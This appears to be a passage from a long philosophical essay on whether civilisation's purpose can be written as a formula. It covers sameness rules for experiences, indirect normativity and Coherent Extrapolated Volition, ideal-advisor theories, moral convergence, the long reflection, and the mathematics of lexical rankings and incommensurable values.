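His second repair is to treat the sameness rule as one of the ethical questions we are uncertain about. A "lumper" thinks a thousand variations on a joy are basically one thing, while a "splitter" thinks each is precious. Suppose the lumper recognises ten kinds of experience, the splitter thinks every experience is its own kind, and there are resources for 10,000 equally good experiences. The museum, with 70 experiences, achieves 99% of the possible value for the lumper but only 0.7% for the splitter. Using all the resources on a single kind achieves 100% for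 the splitter but 10% for the lumper. A thousand experiences of each kind satisfies both almost completely, so a formula that gives extra weight to the lowest score would rank that option highest.

This is a good answer to an adversary with only those two rules. But it measures each verdict as a share of the best possible future, the kind of scale Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. Somebody also has to decide which sameness rules are reasonable enough to include.

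The third repair assigns value to the development of a mind over time rather than to an experience. The ten-thousandth child who learns to read then counts in full, because her own mind has developed a great deal. A mind created only to repeat an old joy counts for almost nothing. This deals with the copies, but it seems unfair to people who are simply content. A retired man who rereads his favourite novels every winter may not be developing at all, but his winters still seem worth having.

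The writer uses the same kind of caution three times, for the worst-off beings, for rival theories of value and for rival sameness rules. He takes this as weak evidence that the formula captures something real. The evidence is weak because giving extra weight to the worst case is a natural response to almost any worry.

He admits that an adversary could still fake development in throwaway minds. Each time he closed a loophole, new failures appeared in whatever he had defined least well. He therefore wants to stop adding terms and write down three or four definitions of "the same experience" that would be acceptable under serious ethical theories. He doesn't know whether a future that satisfies all of them would be rich or cramped. He also thinks people would still have to decide what they care about, whatever terms the formula used, and that a formula that seemed to remove this need would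 be misleading.

### Whether value forms a field

The writer says that almost every proposal about what a good future should maximise is some operation on the field of fun. One commenter thinks this is completely false of good futures in general. Rules against lying, ideals of character and loyalty to a tradition don't fit naturally into a map of how good each moment feels. Utilitarianism that counts satisfied desires doesn't fit either, because the field around a person doesn't show whether she really got what she wanted. Even happiness may not have a density at each point, since a person's happiness isn't the sum of the happiness of her atoms.

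The writer could say that his field was only a starting point. His third repair already moves away from it, because we can't tell from the density of fun at each moment whether one mind is developing or two minds are taking turns. With enough information about who lives where, what they remember and what they want, a formula could cover many more views, but its results would then depend mostly on that information.

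Another commenter thought the writer had skipped the difficult part, which is working out what counts as fun and how it adds up across people and time. If we knew that, the commenter argued, we would only have to increase fun.

The first commenter also mentions views on which people shouldn't work out what is good in one era and carry it out in another. On those views, people go on living thoughtful, ethical lives and revise their aims as they do.

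## Defining the goal as what people would want on reflection

If nobody can list everything that people value, a formula could name a way of finding out instead. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from a wiki on mathematics and AI, does this in one line, where *w* is a possible world:

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

Defining the goal as what people would want on reflection gives every history a value, so the definition is a formula of purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy "indirect normativity". The formula is short because it leaves almost everything to a person and a process of reflection. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this kind of definition to defining the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. The comparison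 is fair only if reflection also has exactly one result.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers developed the idea long before anyone wanted to program it. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary human being. The theory gives a single answer only if all such observers would react alike, and two perfectly informed and impartial people might still disagree about how much equality matters.

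Peter Railton defined what is good for a person by what an advisor, a fully informed version of that person, would want for them. In his example from 1986, Lonnie is ill and homesick in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are what is good for him. Railton's definition depends on what the advisor would want for the real Lonnie, not for himself. An advisor who knows every street in the city has no use for a map, but he would want the real Lonnie to carry one.

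David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it, so an addict who hates his craving doesn't value the drug. Lewis admitted that people might not all be disposed alike, so whether everyone shares any values is partly a question of psychology. Even if we knew exactly what each person would value on reflection, a formula for civilisation would still have to combine those values.

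### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to define such a goal for the whole of humanity. He wanted a superintelligent AI to have a goal that didn't depend on its programmers' moral opinions. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, since Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

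Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish for if we were improved in a series of ways. The table lists these improvements in order, and its last column gives an assessment of the assumptions behind each one.

| Part of the definition | What the AI has to work out | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If we knew more | Which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was | New facts change his wishes in a predictable way |
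| Thought faster | What he would prefer after another week of thinking | More thinking makes his wishes better |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Whether he would still want to kill Steve if he had less of the hatred he disapproves of | His wish to be kinder represents him better than his hatred does |
| Had grown up farther together | How people's views would develop as they influenced one another | A model can include good influences without the bad ones |
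| Where our wishes converge and cohere | Which wishes are predictable and widely shared | We can compare the strength of different people's wishes |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Which of his desires Fred would want the AI to count | He can answer this before he knows what he wants overall |
| Interpreted as we wish | Whether people would want to replace the whole procedure | The first version is good enough to choose a better one |

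Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of what someone would want. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

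Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He doesn't give a formula, but suppose we multiply the number of people by the strength and clarity of their wish. Sixty people with a wish of strength 1 and clarity 0.5 count for 30, while ten people with a wish of strength 4 and clarity 1 count for 40. If the second group's strength were 2, they would count for only 20 and lose. The result therefore depends on how we compare the strength of different people's wishes, which is the problem Robbins raised. The AI can't leave this problem for humanity to solve on reflection, because it needs a scale before it can work out what humanity would say.

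Yudkowsky also wanted the procedure to be more cautious about acting than about refraining. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand, he thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Two days after writing most of this, he decided he had confused a good place to live with a good way to begin. The volition should be an "initial dynamic", used mainly to work out what people would want in its place. They might choose a constitution, a different kind of AI, or nothing at all. If they would rather not have anyone carry out their extrapolated wishes, the system should shut itself down.

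That makes the programmers' first attempt matter less, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people were still selfish on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to add a bill of rights because he expects at least three in ten of the rights he chose would be mistakes. Instead, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

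His argument for including everybody is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are able to build such an AI and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. We would advise them to ask what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than follow their present convictions. He thinks we should take the same advice ourselves. This is a good argument against writing one's own opinions into the goal, though it doesn't show that the people we include would agree.

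### One brain and a very long time

Yudkowsky left most of the technical details open. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal precisely. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes his proposal in two steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of a single human brain.
2. Specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good.

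*U* is then whatever utility function the brain comes up with. An AI might not need to run the simulation, because it could reason about the likely result, much as we can tell there are more than a million primes below 2^(2^100) without counting them.

Christiano claims only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution.

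According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, some of the proposal's seemingly technical choices are ethical. The paper's author notices that hunger makes him less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But we may sympathise with hungry people partly because we know what hunger is like, so perhaps the simulated person should feel hunger but make no decisions until they have eaten. The length of the simulation is also a choice, and hardly anyone has useful intuitions about whether three hundred years of moral philosophy is better than nine hundred. Choosing whose brain to simulate would be even more controversial, so the author prefers Yudkowsky's version.

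### Too many lives for one viewpoint

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single advisor could know every possible life in the way needed to compare them. A woman who has never wanted to leave her Amish village experiences it differently from someone who remembers ten years as a city trader. An advisor with both sets of memories can't see the village as the first woman does, because not knowing the alternatives is part of what her life is like.

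The advisor could try the lives one at a time, but then her memories of the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Ten lives can be tried in 3,628,800 orders, and if her final ranking depends on the order, there is no single ranking she would reach. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, but she would have to remember them all to compare them, and the original difficulty would return.

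J. David Velleman had raised a related problem in 1988. If we should want whatever we would want after vividly considering the facts, we still need to know which presentation of the facts should count. We can learn the same fact from a table of figures, a photograph or a novel, and each may move us differently. A smoker might be unaffected by the statistics on lung cancer but quit after an afternoon on a hospital ward.

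Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why the advisor's opinion should have any authority. To appreciate every life the person could lead, the advisor would need sensitivities that the real person lacks, and acquiring them might make her somebody else. Lonnie can trust an advisor who knows more about dehydration, but it is less clear why he should trust one who has also been a monk, a general and a concert pianist, and who now considers his attachment to his home town childish.

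Railton's two-step definition helps with this, because the advisor has to say what she would want the real person to want, given what he is like. She may prefer chamber music and still want Lonnie to go to the football. But she has to know how good the football is for Lonnie, and Sobel doubts her judgement of this.

Another reply is to keep only the results that don't depend on the order. Three lives, for example, have six possible orders. If the advisor ranks the sailor's life above the trader's in all six, we can accept that ranking. If she ranks the nun's above the trader's in only three, we leave that comparison open. Yudkowsky would treat such variation as spread, and wants the AI to keep options open where people's extrapolated wishes don't settle a question. This seems sensible to me, but it produces a partial ranking, which may not contain a best history to aim for.

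A defender can also say that our present desires depend on order and framing at least as much as the desires we would have on reflection. Someone may have become a soldier only because she met a recruiting sergeant before she met a botanist. Sobel's and Velleman's arguments show that reflection may not have a unique result, but they don't give us a reason to prefer our present desires.

As for Rosati's worry, Yudkowsky gives distant selves less influence, especially over what to do rather than what to avoid. He also warns against giving our present reactions too much weight. Most Americans of 1800 would have found much of American life in 2000 disgusting, including interracial marriage, and he thinks something about even the best future is bound to horrify us. If he is right, as he may well be, the Last Judge is a weak safeguard, because a judge from 1800 might have vetoed the end of slavery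 if he had seen what came after it.

### Whether people would end up in the same place

Even if each person's reflection has a definite result, a formula for humanity would still need the results to agree, or some way to combine them if they don't. Yudkowsky's phrase "where the extrapolation converges" leaves open how often they would agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain kind of mathematical grid can end up completely empty. Nobody could have predicted the second wish from the hunter-gatherer's concerns alone, and it isn't clear that both people would want the same things if they knew more.

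MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that, even under fairly good conditions, we shouldn't expect most people to both agree on what is best and be motivated to pursue it. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a desire theorist can both support a vaccine, for example. But with much more advanced technology, the hedonist might want to create uniformly blissful beings with hardly any preferences, and the desire theorist might see little value in them.

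Part of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly 3 kilometres apart after 100 miles. On this picture, the closeness of our moral views now is weak evidence of how close they would be after a million years of thinking.

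MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are weak evidence that moral views improve and converge over time. We judge the past by modern values, so it is hardly surprising that history seems to have moved towards them. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated people organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

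Their main argument is a dilemma about what morality is:

1. If there are moral facts that don't depend on our attitudes, the truth may well strike most people as strange. They might accept it without caring, or avoid learning it because they suspect that it would be demanding.
2. If there are no such facts, nothing independent of people's starting points pulls them towards the same view, and small differences between views can matter enormously.

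Two people who both become classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently. If each wants to fill the galaxies with their own preferred experience, each may regard the other's future as nearly worthless. People could also reflect in different ways. Each person has to decide how much weight to give to simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

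I think the dilemma is less decisive than it looks. The analogy of the walkers leaves out the possibility that one moral view is much easier to defend than the others. People might then reach it from many directions, like travellers who all notice a beacon on the same hill. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses that image, though its author isn't confident enough in the beacon to bet the future on it. The walkers also never speak to each other, whereas Yudkowsky's people grow up together. Talking would probably bring their views closer, though the Mormon case suggests that good arguments wouldn't always be the reason.

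Yudkowsky can add that his procedure needs less agreement than MacAskill and Moorhouse are looking for. They want people to agree on what a mostly great future looks like, while he mainly wants agreement on a next step. He guesses that people are most likely to converge where the need is most obvious, as with preventing extinction. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure as emergency aid, but a much weaker one of it as a complete formula of purpose, which has to rank the futures that people would go on arguing about.

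People who never agree could still trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a small minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers this kind of bargain the most likely route to a very good future. Trade works badly when two groups want to use every galaxy for different things, as with two religions that each want all worship to go to their own god. It also allows threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless people who care about animals hand over resources.

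MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10%. Even if trade achieves all he hopes, the outcome of a bargain depends on who has power when it begins and what happens if the talks fail, so people can agree on how to divide the galaxies without establishing which history would be best.

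### Learning what is worth wanting

All these procedures assume that someone could find out what is worth wanting by thinking for long enough. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people also need to try different ways of life, in what he called "experiments of living". Temperaments differ, and often nobody can tell in advance what will suit someone.

Mill had been part of such an experiment himself. His father brought him up on Bentham's principles, and at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover and convinced him that he had neglected the cultivation of feeling, which he hadn't learned from the enormous amount of moral philosophy he had already read.

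The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could gather it. Much of it is practical and local, like a shipper's knowledge of which boats are about to sail half empty. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

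Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. History depends partly on what people discover, and discoveries can't be predicted this way because anyone who could say today what we will learn tomorrow would already know it.

The objections to writing the goal as a formula are much stronger together than separately. If we learn what is worth wanting by living, and each of us learns only a small part of it, then a formula written today leaves out what people will learn from ways of living that nobody has tried yet. Adding terms won't help, because we don't know which ones are missing. Better data about what people value now won't help either, because their values will change as they find new things to value.

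The indirect strategy seems to avoid this by specifying the process of discovery instead of its results. But the AI still has to predict how that process would go. If it simulates people's experiments in full detail, the simulated people may really live those lives, including any suffering, and the AI will have carried out the experiments. If it takes a shortcut, it may miss what people could have learned only by living those lives. Yudkowsky was aware of part of this problem. He wanted to avoid conscious simulations, but worried that this restriction might bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting.

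He can partly answer Popper, whose argument shows only that nobody can predict their own future discoveries. A parent can often predict what a child is about to learn, and a far more capable mind might be able to do the same for us. Hayek's argument also applies more easily to means than to ends. The price of cigarettes reflects a lot of information about who wants them and what they cost to make, but it doesn't show whether smoking is worth wanting. Mill's argument is the hardest to answer, because his example is about an end, and the person who had to learn it was already unusually reflective.

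### The Cosmos Institute and the Saturation View

The Cosmos Institute used all three arguments against MacAskill's Saturation View in a 2026 essay. The essay names Mill and Popper but not Hayek, though its last section shares the title of his Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge". According to the essay, MacAskill is right to prefer a varied future to one full of copies but wrong about why. Variety matters because people develop and discover things by living among others who are different. No theorist can put together what artisans, traders and families each know about their own circumstances, since much of that knowledge exists only in what they do. The essay adds that an answer gains its standing from open argument, where others can object and propose alternatives.

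Citing Popper here is a little unfair, because he was attacking people who claimed to know where history was going, while MacAskill's theory ranks possible futures without predicting which will happen. Still, the theory needs a landscape of all possible kinds of experience, and Popper's point that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" is a good reason to doubt that anyone could describe one now.

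The essay's own explanation of why variety matters also has a gap. The essay argues that most people would prefer a varied world to one in which a designer has already worked out which life is best and made copies of it. But if variety matters only because it leads to discoveries, it no longer matters once the designer knows which life is best. The Cosmos Institute would have to either argue that there is always more to discover or agree with MacAskill that variety has some value of its own.

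A natural reply is that we have to compare futures anyway. A government that decides whether to bury nuclear waste or subsidise births is choosing between futures, and leaving the decision to markets or custom is also a choice. The essay accepts most of this, including that comparing futures is fine and that some are much better than others. When a reader asked whether it would be better not to theorise at all, its author answered that he objected only to putting preferences into a formal function and presenting the output as if someone had derived it, and he credited MacAskill with admitting that he had chosen his. The objection that remains is mostly a warning against taking the numbers too seriously.

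Mill wouldn't have gone much further than that. He wrote in *On Liberty* that utility was "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions", and an experiment in living can succeed or fail only if something counts as success. The objection is strong against a formula used as a guide, but weaker against one used as a standard. Another reader asked the Cosmos Institute whether we should compute the process by which people discover the best future, since nobody can compute the future itself. This is close to what Yudkowsky was trying to do, but in the reader's version people would actually have to carry out the process.

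### Good conditions for deciding

Some philosophers therefore suggest that humanity should aim to reach a position where it can make the big decisions well. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time working out what to do with its future. He calls this period the long reflection.

The delay might lose surprisingly little value. If humanity could last a million years and spent a thousand of them on reflection that had no value in itself, it would lose 0.1% of the total value under Ord's curve. A slightly better choice of direction would more than make up for that.

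The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. He argues that the world would need an authority strong enough to suppress competition everywhere, to stop anyone from settling the galaxy or redesigning themselves in the meantime, and that such an authority might never give up its power. Mill would probably object that people won't learn much if they postpone everything important for a thousand years. Supporters can answer that only irreversible steps have to wait. People could go on founding communities and raising children in new ways, so long as nobody fixed the outcome for everyone else. But MacAskill acknowledged in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that preventing that means making at least a few rules permanent.

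MacAskill now uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral points of view, many futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. He offers it as an alternative to utopia, partly because utopian movements did so much harm in the twentieth century.

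To see how far this avoids a formula, here are invented chances of reaching a nearly ideal future from three starting points, as judged by two theories of value:

| Starting point | Nearly ideal for a hedonist | Nearly ideal for a pluralist |
|---|---|---|
| Present course | 10% | 10% |
| Many independent societies | 30% | 40% |
| One world parliament | 40% | 25% |

The hedonist and the pluralist can agree to abandon the present course without settling their dispute, because both alternatives are better on either theory. But they can't choose between the independent societies and the parliament without deciding which theory to believe, or how much weight to give each, and that again requires comparing values on a common scale.

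These proposals leave most of the formula for later, which may be the best approach. People who reflect for a thousand years will know more than we do, and they may decide that they never needed an equation. But before the reflection starts, someone has to decide who takes part. Yudkowsky would begin with the billions of people alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would have no vote in the first round.

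## Values that a single number cannot represent

Some rankings do not match any assignment of numbers. So even if people finished reflecting and agreed on how every pair of histories compares, they might still be unable to write their ranking as a formula for civilisation's purpose.

A function *V* represents a ranking if one option gets a higher number than another exactly when it is better, and the same number exactly when the two are equally good. When options differ in measurable amounts, such as hours of leisure or litres of clean water, three conditions together guarantee that a function exists:

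- Completeness: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, anything similar enough to A is better than anything similar enough to B.

The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so a numerical function can't represent a ranking that lacks either property. For example, the three residents' votes on the library, the pool and the park formed a cycle, so *V*(library) would have to be greater than itself.

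With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are also enough for numbers to represent the ranking. We can score each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the sea is the best holiday, and the city and the mountains are equally good, the sea gets 3 and the others get 2 each.

When there are infinitely many options, these conditions may not be enough to guarantee a utility function. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* argues that even Fama and Miller got this wrong in their writing on finance. The preferences can lack continuity. Harsanyi's continuity axiom concerned small chances, whereas this condition concerns small changes in the options themselves.

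### Putting one value strictly first

One way to respect Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures is to compare histories by the higher ones and use the lower ones only to break ties. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

A lexical ranking is complete and transitive but not continuous. A life with 5 units of higher pleasure and 1 of lower is better than a life with 5 and 0, but worse than a life with 5.000001 and 0.

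Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no function represents a ranking like this. To see why, let the level of higher pleasure, *h*, be any number between 0 and 1, and let the lower pleasure be either 0 or 1. Suppose some function *V* represented the ranking.

1. At each level *h*, adding the lower pleasure is an improvement, so *V*(*h*, 1) is greater than *V*(*h*, 0). There is an interval between those two numbers.
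2. If *k* is a higher level than *h*, then *V*(*k*, 0) is greater than *V*(*h*, 1). So the intervals for different levels never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning one whole number divided by another. If we choose one fraction from each interval, different levels get different fractions.
4. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on. We could therefore list all the levels too.
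5. But nobody can list all the numbers between 0 and 1. Given any list, we can write a decimal whose first digit differs from that of the first number, whose second digit differs from that of the second number, and so on. That decimal isn't on the list.
6. So *V* does not exist.

According to Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, a function can represent a complete and transitive ranking if and only if we can list some of the options so that, whenever A is better than B, something on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. In the example, every level of higher pleasure would need its own entry, and there are too many levels to list.

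The result is less damaging to a formula than it may seem. If higher pleasures come in whole units, as they would if we counted them in Edgeworth's just perceivable increments, this function represents the lexical ranking, where *l* is the amount of lower pleasure:

*V* = *h* + *l* / (1 + *l*)

A history with *h* = 3 and no lower pleasure scores 3, while one with *h* = 2 and a thousand units of lower pleasure scores only 2.999. But the function fails when we add risk. Suppose one option guarantees 2 units of higher pleasure and 9 of lower, while a gamble gives an even chance of 2 or 3 units of higher pleasure and no lower pleasure. The certain option scores 2.9 and the gamble averages 2.5, but someone who puts higher pleasures strictly first would prefer the gamble because it offers more of them on average.

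We could also give each history two numbers, and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. A civilisation could still aim for the history with the best pair, even without a single number to maximise.

Probably few people rank values this way. Someone who did would give up every comfort in life for one extra second of poetry. The philosopher James Griffin called this kind of priority trumping, and distinguished it from a weaker kind in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another. If *h* can vary continuously, the function above expresses the weaker kind, because one whole unit of higher pleasure outweighs any amount of lower pleasure but a hundredth of a unit doesn't. Mill's judges may have meant only this weaker priority, which a single number can represent.

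### Two careers

Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better to her, even after careful thought. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, say with £500 a year more, would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, because £500 doesn't settle a choice like this.

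Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. If it works, *V* can't assign numbers to both careers. Since neither is better, *V* would have to give them the same number. The better-paid version of the legal career would then get a higher number than music, although it isn't better than music.

Chang (2013) says in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The word can describe values with no common unit, or options, such as two careers, where neither is better and they are not equally good.

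Some philosophers think one career is better and the person choosing can't tell which. Similarly, someone looking at two distant hills may be unable to tell which is taller, even after learning that one is an inch taller than the map says. Ignorance probably explains many hard choices, since people know little about how their careers will turn out. It is a less convincing explanation if the person choosing knows exactly how both careers would go and still finds neither better.

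Raz, Chang and Broome give three other explanations:

| | How the careers compare | Why £500 doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | They are incomparable: neither is better, and they are not equally good | No common scale measures both careers |
| Chang | They are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal | Options can stay on a par after a small improvement |
| Broome | It is indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald | The improvement is too small to end the indeterminacy |

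Chang argues for parity by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a really bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable people incomparable, so she works back up the series and concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo too. But the same reasoning would show that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. Since losing many hairs does make a man bald, many small differences in creativity may also make two people incomparable.

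Broome argues that the kind of gap Raz describes is incompatible with vagueness. In a series of legal careers, each paying slightly more than the one before, a career in music might be better than the first and worse than the last. According to Raz, there is a stretch in between where neither music nor law is better. The upper end of that stretch is presumably vague, so at some salary music is definitely not better than law, but it is unclear whether law is better than music. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that law is then better, because the claim that music is better is definitely false and the claim that law is better is not. This contradicts the assumption that it was unclear whether law is better. Broome concludes that the whole stretch must be vague.

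Critics have found many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Broome's argument weaker as a result. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also questions it, and presents a formal model in which some options are incommensurable and other comparisons are vague. Broome's view is still simpler. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" can be vague, so we may not need a fourth relation.

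None of the three explanations leaves us with a single correct function. On Broome's view, many functions are acceptable, each based on a different way of making "better" precise.

### Conflict between values

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin made a case for pluralism that applies to whole societies. He argued that liberty, equality, justice and other ultimate ends conflict, so people can't have all of them in full and have to choose. He thought the belief in a final harmony of all values was false, and dangerous because people had sacrificed others to it.

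Even if Berlin is right that no possible history contains everything worth having, that doesn't rule out a single formula for civilisation's purpose. Someone who can't afford both a piano and a holiday may know exactly how much of one she would give up for the other. To rule out a formula, Berlin must also claim that no common measure settles every conflict between liberty and equality. Regret over the value we gave up doesn't establish this, because, as Griffin noticed, someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

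Raz argues that some goods can't exist for people who put a price on them. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't think that companionship is simply worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be making a mistake. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. If Raz is right, a civilisation whose members all believed in a formula with an exchange rate between money and marriage might lose one of the goods that the formula counts. The formula could still be a correct standard for judging the civilisation, even though it would be a bad guide for its members' decisions.

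Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons of value are neither true nor false because nobody has a use for them. She thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art by overall merit, and better to follow a whim on a free Sunday than to calculate how best to spend it. In another of her examples, someone who could save her dying mother only by ending a friendship would think about what she owes to each of them, not about which relationship has more value.

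Chang replies that people sometimes need such comparisons. A curator with room for one painting in a bomb shelter has to choose, even if ranking paintings is normally pointless. This is a good reply about particular decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a complete ranking of histories. A government deciding whether to build a railway compares a few possible futures and can leave most of the rest unranked.

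### What an incomplete ranking can still decide

An incomplete ranking can rule out many options. A set of functions, rather than a single one, can represent such a ranking if one option counts as better than another only when every function in the set gives it a higher number.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who could either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose four societies have the invented scores below, and reasonable people give freedom a weight between 0.4 and 0.7 and security the rest.

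| Society | Security | Freedom | Total if freedom's weight is 0.4 | Total if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The totals change steadily with the weight, so if one society scores higher than another at both ends of the range, it scores higher throughout. A and B are both better than C, and B is better than D. We can therefore reject C and D without deciding how much freedom is worth, but we can't choose between A and B.

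Sen argues that this is enough for a justified choice. He distinguishes optimising, which means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, which means choosing something that no alternative beats. Here no society is optimal, but choosing either A or B counts as maximising.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, illustrates the difference with a promise to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Britain. If you take her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can complain if she later learns that another sight is more impressive, but not if Stonehenge is impressive in such a different way that neither outranks the other.

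Sen's test can be too permissive. If freedom's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, no single society would score higher than D at every weight, so D would pass even though either A or B scores higher at each weight.

Permissive rules also allow people to drift. Someone may choose music over law, then switch to a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, and then to a slightly worse musical career than her first. Each choice is permissible because neither career is better than the other, but she ends up worse off than she started. Chang thinks she can avoid this by committing to one career, which gives her a new reason to stick to it. Broome thinks she isn't irrational as long as she disowns her earlier choice. A civilisation seems more likely to drift than a person, because the people who make the later choices may never have heard of the earlier ones.

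Risk makes incomplete rankings stranger still. Here is a version of a case from Caspar Hare, in which a coin decides someone's career and she can choose between two tickets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Law, with a £500 bonus | Music, with a £500 bonus |
| Second ticket | Music | Law |

Hare thinks she should take the first ticket, which gives her the same chance of each career plus a bonus. Using a set of functions leads to the same choice, because the first ticket has the higher expected value on all of them. But she knows that the first ticket's result won't be better than the second's, however the coin lands. So anyone who represents incomplete values with a set of functions has to accept that one gamble can be better than another even when its result is certain not to be better.

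### Rights and promises as rankings

Rights, promises and dignity don't seem to be amounts of anything. Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. We can replace something that has a price with something of equal value, but nothing can replace a person. Respecting people's dignity means treating them in certain ways, and gives us no reason to create more people just to increase the amount of dignity in the world.

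Many philosophers nevertheless try to express such duties as rankings of outcomes, a method they call "consequentialising". They include whatever is important about an act under a moral theory in the description of the outcome. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, a history with a broken promise ranks lower than an otherwise similar one without it.

That isn't always enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But two broken promises are worse than one, so a ranking that counts broken promises favours the history in which Abe breaks his. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking:

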